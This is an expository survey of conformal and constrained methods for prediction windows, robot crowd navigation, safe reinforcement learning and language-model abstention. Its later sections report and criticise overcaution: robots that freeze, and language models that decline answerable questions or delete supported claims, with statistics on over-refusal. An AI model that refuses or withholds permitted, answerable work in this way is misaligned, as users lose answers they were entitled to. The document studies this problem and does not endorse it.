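Srinivas points out, though, that any method whose coverage always tends to 1 − α on arbitrary data, as Gibbs and Candès's does, must have a very large competitive ratio on some sequences. A company can still get its actual miss rate down to 5% by running Srinivas's algorithm with a stricter target, which would have to be about 0.35% with μ = 5 and the count above. The width guarantee would then be relative to the best window that covers 99.65% of parcels, which could be much wider than the one that covers 95%.

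### No single algorithm is best on both kinds of data

The two settings of Srinivas's algorithm suit different data, and a company rarely knows which kind it has. Gui and colleagues showed that one algorithm can do well on both kinds if only coverage matters and the long-run constraint is not too strict. Srinivas proves that no single algorithm can do well on both once width matters too.

After 1,000 of 10,000 parcels, the allowance of 500 misses equals half the parcels so far. If all later parcels arrive punctually, the best fixed window can leave out 500 of those first 1,000, which for some distributions of arrival times makes it many times narrower than a window that covers 95% of them. To keep its ratio low in case this happens, the company must already be using windows that miss about half its parcels. If arrivals don't change, most of those misses were unnecessary.

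After t parcels, this precaution allows a miss rate of 500/t. Between the 500th parcel and the 10,000th, these rates add up to 500 × ln 20, or about 1,500 misses. Including the first 500 parcels, all of which are misses, the total is about 2,000, or about 20% of parcels. The other setting would miss close to 5% on the same data.

Srinivas constructs a distribution that forces this choice on every algorithm throughout the record. If an algorithm keeps its widest set within a factor μ on all data, then on some independent draws its misses must be of order αT times the smaller of ln(1/α) and log(1/w)/log μ. For a 5% target, the smaller number is 3.0. The proof's constants are loose, and its explicit bound exceeds αT only for targets below about 0.3%. The setting for arbitrary data matches this bound up to a constant and sampling error. An algorithm might still use narrower sets than this one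 on exchangeable data, since the theorem limits only the number of misses.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2025) makes the opposite choice: it keeps the coverage guarantee on all data and lets the width vary. It treats prediction as a repeated game in which each round is scored on whether the interval misses and how wide it is. The strategy forecasts how the next outcome is likely to compare with a fixed set of past errors, then picks the narrowest interval that would meet the coverage target if the forecast were right.

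The long-run miss rate is at most α for any data. On exchangeable data, the average width approaches that of standard conformal prediction. If the errors shift once to a new distribution, the average width approaches the width suited to that distribution. The learner needs no advance information about which case applies. If an opponent chooses the data, however, the width is only guaranteed to be at most the full range. The alternating predictor also meets this bound, so this guarantee does not rule out a degenerate solution.

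Strict coverage requires far less extra width when conditions are stable. Liu studied how much is needed to keep the running number of misses under the hard cap when the learner already knows the data's distribution. Under some conditions on how width depends on coverage, the smallest possible total of extra width over T rounds grows like log T if the total matters only at a final round known in advance. It grows like T^(1/3) if the expected total has to stay low at every round, and like √T if the evaluator picks the worst round of each run afterwards. In a simulation of the every-round requirement with a 10% target and 16,380 rounds, the smallest possible total was about 5.7 times the full range. For the parcel company, that would be an average of 15 seconds of extra width per parcel.

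Liu also tested Gibbs and Candès's method on California house prices. Without a safeguard, it exceeded the cap in every run, by up to 12 misses. Predicting the full range whenever another miss would break the cap prevented this, and increased the average width by 2.9% with one predictor and 4.1% with another. So the much larger factors in Srinivas's bounds come mainly from not knowing the scale of future outcomes, and enforcing a strict cap on misses adds little.

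### What a fixed interval leaves out

Srinivas's standard resembles external regret, since both compare the learner with one fixed choice on the same data. But with ordinary regret, guarantees for arbitrary data are essentially as good as those for independent draws. A learner that always does as well as the best choice for current conditions cannot do worse overall than the best fixed choice. This is no longer true when the learner must meet a coverage constraint while minimizing width.

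Suppose parcels arrive evenly over a ten-minute period on ordinary days and evenly over the whole twelve hours on strike days, and 5% of parcels arrive on strike days. The table compares one fixed window with the daily optimum, Srinivas's term for the narrowest window that gives 95% coverage on a given day.

| | Width on ordinary days | Width on strike days | Average width | Overall coverage | Coverage on strike days |
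|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 95.1% | 1.4% |
| Daily optimum | 9.5 minutes | 11.4 hours | 43 minutes | 95% | 95% |

The company that adapts perfectly has a competitive ratio of about 4.3. The fixed window scores better because it uses nearly all its permitted misses on strike days, when almost every customer receives a wrong window. The ranking reverses under the measure developed by Liang and colleagues, which compares each round's chance of a miss with the target. The company that adapts perfectly has no error, while the fixed window is off by an average of 9.4 percentage points.

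A fixed comparator can also be too easy to match. Suppose every parcel arrives between 9:00 and 9:10 in the first half of the record and between 19:00 and 19:10 in the second. A fixed window that covers 95% of parcels must be more than ten hours wide. A company that always gives this window has a competitive ratio of 1, even though a ten-minute window would have been enough each day. Checking performance on every interval, as Bhatnagar and colleagues do for pinball regret, would reveal the problem, but Srinivas's ratio is computed only over the whole record. Centring windows on a forecast helps only if the forecast follows the change in arrival times.

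## A robot that keeps clear of pedestrians by not moving

A robot that has to cross a busy square can keep its distance from everyone by standing still in an empty corner, but then it never arrives. This is the equivalent of a whole-day delivery window. Lekeufack and colleagues included such a robot in their navigation experiment.

### One scene from the Stanford campus

The Stanford Drone Dataset is a collection of bird's-eye videos of people moving around the university's campus. Lekeufack and colleagues took one crowded scene and added a simulated robot, always with the same start and goal. As it moves, the robot forecasts where each pedestrian will go next and picks the path with the lowest total of

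distance to the goal − λ × distance to the nearest forecast pedestrian

The weight λ sets how strongly the robot avoids people, and a conformal controller adjusts it during the run. The controller raises λ when the nearest real pedestrian is closer than 2 m and lowers it when that pedestrian is farther away. The target is an average distance of at least 2 m.

The comparison includes an "aggressive" planner, whose weight is always zero, and a "conservative" one, whose weight is always high. Another planner uses Gibbs and Candès's method to build 99% prediction sets for the pedestrians' future positions and then looks for a path that avoids those sets. Distances in the table are to the nearest pedestrian.

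| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Mean distance | 5th percentile | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | none | 8.6 s | yes | 4.06 m | 1.25 m | 0.16 m |
| Prediction sets | 0 | 27.2 s | yes | 5.20 m | 1.84 m | 0.08 m |
| Prediction sets | 0.01 | 26.7 s | yes | 4.58 m | 2.26 m | 0.80 m |
| Prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | yes | 4.77 m | 2.28 m | 0.79 m |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 3.30 m | 0.87 m | 0.61 m |
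| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | no | 3.79 m | 1.68 m | 1.14 m |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 s | no | 3.99 m | 1.69 m | 1.12 m |
| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | no | 3.60 m | 1.70 m | 1.27 m |
| Conservative | none | never | no | 6.29 m | 3.80 m | 2.27 m |

The conformal controller did best. With the three larger step sizes, it reached the goal without a collision and took about two thirds as long as the prediction-set planner. With the smallest step size, the weight changed too slowly and the robot hit someone.

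The 2 m target contributed little to this success. Every planner's mean distance is above 3 m, even the aggressive planner's, which does not try to avoid people. Ranking the runs by mean distance would put the stationary robot first, then four runs with collisions, then the three successful runs.

The mean distance to the nearest person can be large despite close approaches, because time in open space offsets them. A robot that spends half its time 4 m from the nearest person and the other half touching someone has a mean distance of 2 m. The 5th percentile is also misleading. It is higher for all three prediction-set runs than for the successful runs, because a collision can take up much less than 5% of a trip. The minimum distance does separate the runs, since all those with collisions came within 0.81 m of someone and the others stayed more than 1.1 m away. But the stationary robot has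 the best minimum distance too, so judging a robot also requires its time to the goal.

The controller's advantage probably came from reacting quickly. With a large step size, the weight rises sharply as soon as the robot gets close to someone, and the robot swerves. The long-run bound doesn't require this quick reaction, and it also holds for the run that ended in a collision.

Huriot and Sibai later tested their own controller on the same dataset. Their loss measures how much looser the robot's safety constraint was than the constraint calculated from people's true movements. In one scene they tried five targets, and the average loss ended within 0.014 of the target each time. From the strictest target to the loosest, collisions occurred in 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18 video frames. A controller with perfect forecasts and no tuning still had collisions in 13 frames, because the robot could not follow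 its planned speed exactly. Huriot and Sibai state that their bound does not guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions.

Both experiments used recorded pedestrians, who cannot react to a simulated robot. Real people would walk around a parked robot, and many would dodge an aggressive one. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that people change their behaviour when the robot changes its plan, so prediction sets calibrated on people walking without a robot can lose their guarantee. Its method simulates how people would respond to each new plan and recalculates the sets.

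### How prediction sets freeze a robot

The prediction-set planner was slow partly because its sets sometimes became infinite. Gibbs and Candès's method adjusts a working error rate. If that rate starts at the 1% target, one miss with a step size of 0.1 lowers it by 9.9 percentage points, to −8.9%. When the rate is zero or below, the method outputs an infinite set, which no path can avoid, so the robot stops. Each later hit raises the rate by only 0.1 points, so the robot has to wait about 90 updates before it can plan again.

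In the run that Lekeufack and colleagues illustrate, the robot stopped because of forecasting errors about a pedestrian who was far away and not in its path. Such errors don't affect the conformal controller, because its loss depends only on the nearest person. The robot took even longer with a step size of 0, where the sets never adapted, so infinite sets don't explain the whole delay.

Standing still did not keep the robot safe either, because pedestrians sometimes walked into it. Stopping in a crowd does not guarantee safety the way an infinite set guarantees coverage.

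Roboticists knew of this behaviour before anyone used conformal methods for navigation. Trautman's *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) describes the "freezing robot problem", in which a planner in a sufficiently complex environment classifies every way forward as unsafe and stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. One cause is that cautious forecasts for many people together cover all the free space. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that better forecasts alone do not solve the problem, because a dense crowd might leave no gap even if the robot could predict everyone's path exactly. People usually get through because others make room for them, and a planner that does not model this cooperation will keep waiting.

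Counting complete stops understates the problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which robots did not freeze completely until the density reached 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which performance was already three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55. An autonomous car that creeps across a junction without ever stopping is also overcautious. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), which studies robots that guide blind people, describes freezing as an ongoing challenge.

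More recent experiments show the same trade-off over repeated runs. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested several planners in simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people. The prediction-set planner had few collisions, but in denser crowds most of its trips ran out of time, and its success rate fell as low as 0%. With eight people walking towards the robot, its trips took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for the paper's new method.

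In a separate test, they changed only how the planner calibrated its sets, with eight people moving in random directions.

| Calibration | Reached the goal | Runs with a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive sets that can become infinite | 20% | 10% | 58.6 s |
| Bounded sets, simple update | 100% | 20% | 29.5 s |
| Bounded sets, CoCoNav's update | 100% | 20% | 28.8 s |

The planner with the fewest collisions usually failed to arrive, while the other two always arrived but had a collision in one run out of five, so neither collisions nor arrivals alone are enough to judge a planner.

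CoCoNav is designed to prevent freezing by letting the planner enter a prediction set with a penalty. A second step checks whether the resulting path keeps far enough from the sets. If it doesn't, the robot checks a list of alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, it brakes anyway and records that it had no certified action. In the main experiments, with ten runs per setting, the robot reached its goal at least 80% of the time and collided in at most 10% of runs.

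Unusually, the guarantee explicitly accounts for cases where stopping is not safe. The share of rounds in which the robot is too close to someone is at most the target, plus a shrinking error, plus the share of rounds in which it failed to track a pedestrian or had no certified action. Guo and colleagues therefore do not need to assume that a safe action always exists. In a very dense crowd, however, the last term could be large enough to make the bound useless. The bound also does not cover whether the robot reaches its goal.

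### The conveyor belt and the trading agent

Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a factory robot that picks items off a conveyor belt. A faster belt brings more items but makes the robot drop a larger share of them. The controller sets the belt speed between 0 and 1, with a target of at most 5% failed grasps. At speed s, the robot attempts 10√s grasps per step on average, and a fraction 0.2 × s of them fail, but the controller isn't given these formulas.

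The right speed for a 5% failure rate is 0.25, which gives about 4.75 successful grasps per step. Full speed would give 8, but 20% of grasps would fail. At a speed of 0.01, the robot would almost never fail but would pick up only one item per step. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the controller did as well as a benchmark that was given the right speed in advance.

The controller was useful here because successful grasps and failures both increase with speed. Whenever failures are below 5%, the update speeds up the belt and so increases output, until it finds the best speed the 5% limit permits. In the navigation scene, by contrast, even a robot that ignored pedestrians met the distance target, so the target could not determine how cautious the robot should be.

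The trading simulation shows what happens when boldness does not help. The agent trades only when a forecast is far enough from zero, and its loss is the total lost on losing trades, without subtracting gains. With the simulation's settings, a 25% yearly limit on this total lets the agent trade in roughly one hour in ten with the good forecasts and one in fifteen with the bad ones. With the bad forecasts, the agent should then lose about 6% a year in expectation. An agent that never traded would lose nothing, but the controller keeps trading because its losses would otherwise be below the limit. An alternative that used 90% prediction sets was much more cautious and kept its losses well below the limit, but it earned less from the good forecasts.

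Lekeufack and colleagues measured successful grasps and returns separately from the losses that the theorem controls. They also suggest a version that chooses the option with the highest predicted utility among those whose predicted loss is low enough. That version has no guarantee on utility either, which they leave to future work.

### Guaranteeing low regret and few violations

Research on safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error under constraints, offers guarantees of both kinds. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study an agent that repeats a task over many episodes. For a robot, each episode could be one crossing of the square, the loss could be the time taken, and a separate cost could count close approaches to people. The agent must keep its expected cost per episode below a threshold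 while achieving low regret compared with the best policy that satisfies the constraint.

A parked robot fails this test if some permitted policy would cross the square, because the robot's regret grows with every episode. The comparison includes the situations that the other policy would have reached within each episode, so the regret grows even if the robot stayed in a corner where there was nothing useful to do.

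Older methods often added up costs above and below the threshold, which allows the same slack as a long-run average. Stradi and colleagues add up only the excesses, since avoiding a collision today does not repair yesterday's crash. They prove three results, which depend on what the agent knows:

- If some policy satisfies the constraint, the agent can make both regret and total excess grow more slowly than the number of episodes.
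- If the agent also knows a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and knows its costs, it can satisfy the constraint in every episode with high probability.
- If such a policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, the total excess can stay below a constant, however many episodes there are.

The known policy in the second case is often a "do-nothing" policy, which the paper describes as commonly available in practice. The algorithm chooses at random between this policy and a more ambitious one. Suppose the cost threshold is 0.05, doing nothing costs 0, and the agent's pessimistic estimate of the cost of crossing the square is 0.20. The agent can attempt the crossing in 25% of episodes. If more data lower the estimate to 0.10, it can attempt the crossing in half of the episodes.

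If doing nothing has a loss of 0.04, perhaps because people walk into the parked robot, and crossing has an estimated loss of 0.20, the robot can attempt to cross in only about 6% of episodes. The paper proves that some dependence on this margin is unavoidable for any algorithm with sufficiently few violations.

These guarantees address usefulness, but they need stronger assumptions than a conformal controller does. The losses can follow any pattern, but the costs in each episode must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the way actions lead to new situations must not change. The constraint also applies to expected costs, so individual collisions can still happen. Regret is measured only against policies that satisfy the constraint, so if the threshold is so strict that the robot can meet it only by staying parked, parking has zero regret.

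When a constraint is averaged over all actions, frequent stops can also hide dangerous moves. A robot that stands still in 90% of rounds and comes too close to someone in 40% of the others has an overall violation rate of 4%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires its safety guarantee to hold separately for each action, and maximizes the average utility that the agent can certify under that requirement. In its experiments, miss rates for each action were much lower than with earlier methods, while utility remained competitive.

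### Moving away from a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster and colleagues, starts with a safe policy and a second policy that someone has optimized for performance but not tested for safety. It mixes them by limiting how much more likely an action can become:

new probability ∝ the smaller of (optimized probability) and (β × safe probability)

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a robot can wait or go. The safe policy goes 10% of the time and the optimized one 90%. With β = 1, both options get 0.1 before rescaling, so the robot goes half the time. Lowering β to 1/9 gives the safe policy, and raising it to 9 gives the optimized one.

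The method chooses β using data collected under the safe policy. To estimate the new policy's risk, it weights each past action by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take it than the safe policy was. It also assumes the worst possible loss for the next action. It starts from the smallest β and increases it until the estimated risk would exceed the user's tolerance.

How often the robot may go depends heavily on how much data it has. Suppose it has 100 past observations, including ten of going, with no violations. With a 5% tolerance, it may go at most 53% of the time, because the assumed worst case for the next action has a large effect. With 1,000 observations, again without violations, it could adopt the optimized policy in full. If the safe policy had gone only 1% of the time, 100 observations without violations would allow the robot to go about 5% of the time.

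The guarantee applies to the expected loss in each round, not to a running average. The bound includes an extra term for how much β could change if one data point were different. The guarantee assumes that the mix of situations does not shift, and it covers the average over situations, not each kind of situation separately.

Prinster and colleagues tested the policy-control method on three kinds of task:

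- In active learning, where a model chooses which data to collect next, they used three datasets and a 20% tolerance for infeasible choices. The method kept to the tolerance while prediction error fell, and in some cases the error was lower than without the constraint.
- In a simulated version of designing biological molecules, a small language model proposed sequences, many of which broke the rules of the task. Without control, the share of invalid sequences rose above 80%. The method kept that share near the chosen level, and with tolerances above 60% it slightly outperformed the uncontrolled version.
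- In a two-dimensional search problem with a 40% tolerance, violations stayed well below the limit at all three settings of the search algorithm. Rewards were similar to or slightly better than those of the uncontrolled search, which broke the limit.

A further experiment, on medical question answering, tested a related method that filters claims instead of controlling a policy.

The experiments show that a safety limit can improve performance, but the theorem bounds only the loss. It does not guarantee useful behaviour, because it sets no lower limit on reward and does not compare the agent with the best permitted policy. If no larger β passes the check, the method falls back on the safe policy, and the guarantee still holds.

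The gains may also depend on the kind of task. An invalid molecule is both a violation and a wasted attempt, so avoiding violations leaves more attempts for useful candidates. But a robot may save time by passing close to a pedestrian, in which case a stricter limit would slow it down. Performance on the molecule task also improved only when the user tolerated more than 60% invalid proposals, a level that would make no sense for collisions.

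The "do-nothing" policy that helps Stradi and colleagues is a poor starting point for this method. If the safe robot never moves, β times its probability of moving is zero for every β, so the new policy never moves either. The theorem excludes this case by requiring both policies to give some probability to the same actions. Someone must therefore find a way for the robot to move with acceptable risk before the method can calculate how much more it may move.

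## Language models that reduce errors by withholding answers

A language model can avoid giving a wrong answer by replying "I don't know." In selective prediction, a system gives each answer a confidence score and withholds those that score below a threshold. A higher threshold usually means fewer errors but also fewer answers.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 500 questions, a 70% chance on each of 300 and a 30% chance on each of 200. Its confidence scores match these chances. The table shows the expected results of five policies.

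| Policy | Answered | Wrong | Errors per question | Errors per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 255 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 800 | 115 | 11.5% | 14.4% |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 500 | 25 | 2.5% | 5% |
| Answer 200 of those 500, at random | 200 | 10 | 1% | 5% |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

Raising the confidence threshold to 90% lowers both errors per question and errors per answer, because the answers it removes are wrong more often than the ones it keeps. Withholding answers at random lowers only errors per question. Any model can bring that rate to zero by answering no questions, however poor its confidence scores are.

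Someone reading an answer needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong. This rate is harder to control than the share of all questions answered wrongly, because raising the confidence threshold for answering can increase it. For example, if a model is most confident about a popular misconception, a very high threshold may leave only wrong answers. The share of all questions answered wrongly can never rise with the threshold, and the simplest guarantees depend on this.

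### Declining whole questions

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) have a model give its most likely answer and ten random alternatives. They use a further prompt to count how many alternatives agree with that answer, and the system declines to answer if the count is below a threshold. They set the threshold with a method that limits errors per question.

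The threshold is set using n calibration questions with known answers. For a target error rate α, it is the lowest threshold at which the system gives at most α(n + 1) − 1 wrong answers on those questions. With a 10% target and 1,000 calibration questions, the limit is 99 wrong answers. If the next question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the chance of a wrong answer is at most α. Unlike a long-run loss bound, this guarantee no longer holds if the source of the questions changes. Both rely on a safe action, which here is declining to answer. According to the paper, a policy of always declining has zero loss.

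In one experiment, Google's Gemini Pro answered puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. The system used 3,200 calibration questions and aimed to give wrong answers on at most 10% of all questions, including those it declined. When it used agreement between answers to decide whether to respond, it was wrong on 8.2% of questions and declined 11.7%. When it used the probability the model gave to its own text, it was wrong on 8.4% and declined 21.9%. Among the questions it answered, the error rates were 9.3% and 10.8%, so the second version met the target even though more than 10% of its answers were wrong.

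Small calibration sets can make the system decline many questions. With 15 calibration questions and a 10% target, the rule permits no wrong answers, and the agreement version declined about half of the test questions. A stricter calibration rule in the same paper cannot certify a 10% error rate from 40 or fewer questions, even if the model answers all of them correctly. It therefore declines every question, so its measured error rate was zero.

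Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, let the user choose the answer rate instead, which rules out silence. They then calculate a lower bound on the share of answers that are correct. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

share of right answers kept × accuracy without abstention / answer rate

Suppose a model would get half of all questions right, but it answers only 40% of the questions and keeps 60% of its right answers. Then 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 75% of the answers it gives are correct. If its confidence scores were uninformative, it would keep only 40% of its right answers, and 50% of the answers it gives would be correct, the same as without abstention. The formula uses accuracy on the calibration questions as the true accuracy, so it is only approximate for small samples. Across six datasets, the paper's method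 reached 75% on average.

### Deleting doubtful claims

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, so withholding all of it wastes the true ones. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a method called conformal factuality that removes only the doubtful parts:

1. A language model writes an answer and splits it into separate claims.
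2. It scores each claim, for example by writing five more answers and counting how many of them contain the claim.
3. The system deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the rest into a new answer.

To set the threshold, people check the claims in n calibration answers. For each answer, they find the lowest threshold above which no false claim remains. With a 90% target, the system uses the kth smallest of these thresholds, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. If a new question comes from the same source, the lowest such threshold for its answer is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 thresholds. The chosen threshold is therefore high enough with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 90%.

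The proof requires a threshold that is safe for every question. A threshold that deletes everything meets this requirement, because an empty answer counts as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that answers may become uninformative or even empty.

In their experiments with GPT-4, they checked 50 answers from each of three datasets by hand. For biographies, deleting claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80% and left about half of the claims. For questions from Google searches, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and three quarters of the claims remained. For mathematics problems, it also rose by about 15 points, and 90% of the claims remained. The deletions were spread fairly evenly, with most biographies losing about half of their claims. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and a claim about award nominations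 but kept his profession and employer.

Deleting claims works less well when they depend on one another, as in a mathematical proof. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that filtered answers are often incomplete or unhelpful, and that asking a language model to repair them may introduce new false claims. Its method adjusts how the model generates answers instead of editing them afterwards.

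### Empty answers at strict targets

In several experiments from 2026, strict targets left many answers empty. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested models that search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. They took 60 questions from each dataset and split them 100 times into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and TriviaQA. "Supported" means that the same model judged every remaining claim to have support.

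| Target | Natural Questions: non-empty | Of these, supported | TriviaQA: non-empty | Of these, supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| 85% | 46.4% | 74.3% | 84.9% | 86.4% |
| 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| 92.5% | 20.6% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 92.4% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

Stricter targets improved the remaining answers on TriviaQA, but on Natural Questions they mostly produced more empty answers. At the 95% target, 96.4% of the Natural Questions responses counted as fully supported, including the empty ones. Of every 1,000 responses, 903 were empty, 61 contained only supported claims and 36 contained an unsupported one, so only about 63% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. The table gives a higher figure because Rehman and Yeh averaged the rates from separate test sets, which had different numbers of non-empty answers.

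The scoring method is a likely cause. It rates a claim by how similar it is to a retrieved passage and how similar that passage is to the question, so a claim with the wrong date can still closely resemble the passage that gives the right one. The small calibration sets also contributed. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, k is 30, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim determines the threshold and the effective target rises to 30/31, or 96.8%.

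A newer model gave better answers but still left many questions blank. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as an agent that decides when to search again. At the 95% target, 51% of its TriviaQA answers and 17% of its Natural Questions answers were non-empty. On Natural Questions, 89% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, compared with 65% of all answers before filtering. Since only 17% of answers were non-empty after filtering, the filter completely deleted fully supported answers to at least 48% of these questions (65% minus 17%).

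Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found many empty answers at high targets. They treat an empty answer as a failure because they gave the models enough reference material to answer each question. They measure the share of answers that are not empty and how many answers still contain enough correct information to answer the question. They also calculate the second measure using only questions for which the unfiltered answer was sufficient, which isolates the damage done by filtering.

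Their experiments also show that the guarantee can fail when the claims being filtered differ from those used for calibration. When they calibrated the filter on claims from GPT-4 and applied it to a different model, factuality could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

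### Penalties for wrong answers

The opposite problem is a model that guesses too often. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that benchmarks encourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

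They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and scoring it as follows:

- a right answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0 points
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points

If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This equals (p − t)/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a 50% threshold, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper lists 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

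These are the scores for the earlier example with 1,000 questions.

| Policy | No penalty | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 745 | 490 | −20 | −1,550 |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 685 | 570 | 340 | −350 |
| Answer above 90% confidence | 475 | 450 | 400 | 250 |
| Answer 200 of those 500, at random | 190 | 180 | 160 | 100 |
| Answer nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

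Withholding good answers at random now lowers the score at every threshold shown. Always withholding the answer is never the best policy in this table, but it would be at t = 99%, because the model is never more than 95% likely to be right. The parcel company's charge of 0.15 for a refusal and 1 for a miss is the same rule on a different scale, with a threshold of 85%.

The rule leads to good decisions only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 95% confident in its answers but right only 70% of the time. With t = 90%, it will answer and lose two points per question on average. The rule also gives every error the same penalty and every refusal the same score. Kalai and colleagues say that the penalty would ideally reflect real harms, but that this is impractical because the harms depend so much on the application and the user. They also acknowledge that "right", "wrong"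 and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, since a model can hedge, leave out details or ask a question.

The model also has to be given the threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4 points, equivalent to an 80% threshold, to commercial products without including the threshold in their instructions. This measures how the products normally behave, but a product that correctly follows a 50% threshold will lose points for answers that its own threshold justified giving. Kalai and colleagues instead suggest testing each model at several stated thresholds, to see whether it declines to answer more often as the threshold rises.

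### How often current models decline

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores models by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This amounts to a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a 50% threshold. A prompt from the benchmark, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but does not state the threshold.

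When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, has a top score of 54. The table shows how often three models were right, wrong or neither, calculated from the published scores and accuracy or hallucination rates. GPT-5.5 was tested on the earlier version, so its results are not directly comparable.

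| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 (earlier version) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 39% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers of any model on the newer test, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher because it made far fewer errors. Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With the same answers, Claude Fable 5.1 would score higher if the penalty were below about 0.54 points (a threshold of 35%). With a penalty of 4 points, Claude Fable 5.1 would score −20 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 40. That comparison may be unfair to Claude Fable 5.1, which might decline to answer more often if the prompt stated a stricter threshold.

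The benchmark's hallucination rate is less useful on its own. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully right, so a model that always declines has a rate of zero. In an earlier ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. It declined or gave a partly right answer on the other 99% of the questions it did not get fully right.

### Warranted and excessive refusals

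A model cannot know the answers to some questions. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example, because nothing else about a person reveals the date. A model that has not learned the date can only guess, and a refusal is more useful than a false date. Refusals can also prevent errors without reducing the number of right answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave an accurate description 38.8% of the time. Llama was wrong on 30% of questions and declined 31%, while Gemma was wrong on 59% and declined under 3%.

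But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions in the same benchmark. The benchmark paper describes this as a serious limit on usefulness and suggests that a model should at least tell users where to find reliable information when it declines.

An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether the refusals are warranted, so *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) labels questions as answerable or unanswerable and measures accuracy separately for each. Both types are necessary because a model that always refuses would get a perfect score on a test containing only questions it should decline, such as one in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026). The paper's other tests include answerable questions, and on these its method made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline 10% of the time.

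These labels don't specify what a model should do when it is unsure about an answerable question. If the threshold t is 90% and the model has a 60% chance of being right, it should decline, even though its answer would probably have been correct. It is fairer to judge all the withheld answers together. If more than a share t of them would have been right, the model is declining too much. Evaluators can often check this, because they can look at the answers a filter deleted or ask a model that declined for its best guess. A lender, by contrast, cannot see whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

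For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, between 58% and 79% of the answers that the filter deleted completely were fully supported. Withholding the whole group is excessive for a user with a 50% threshold. It is reasonable for a user with a 90% threshold if nothing distinguishes the good answers from the bad, but a better confidence score could recover many of the good ones.

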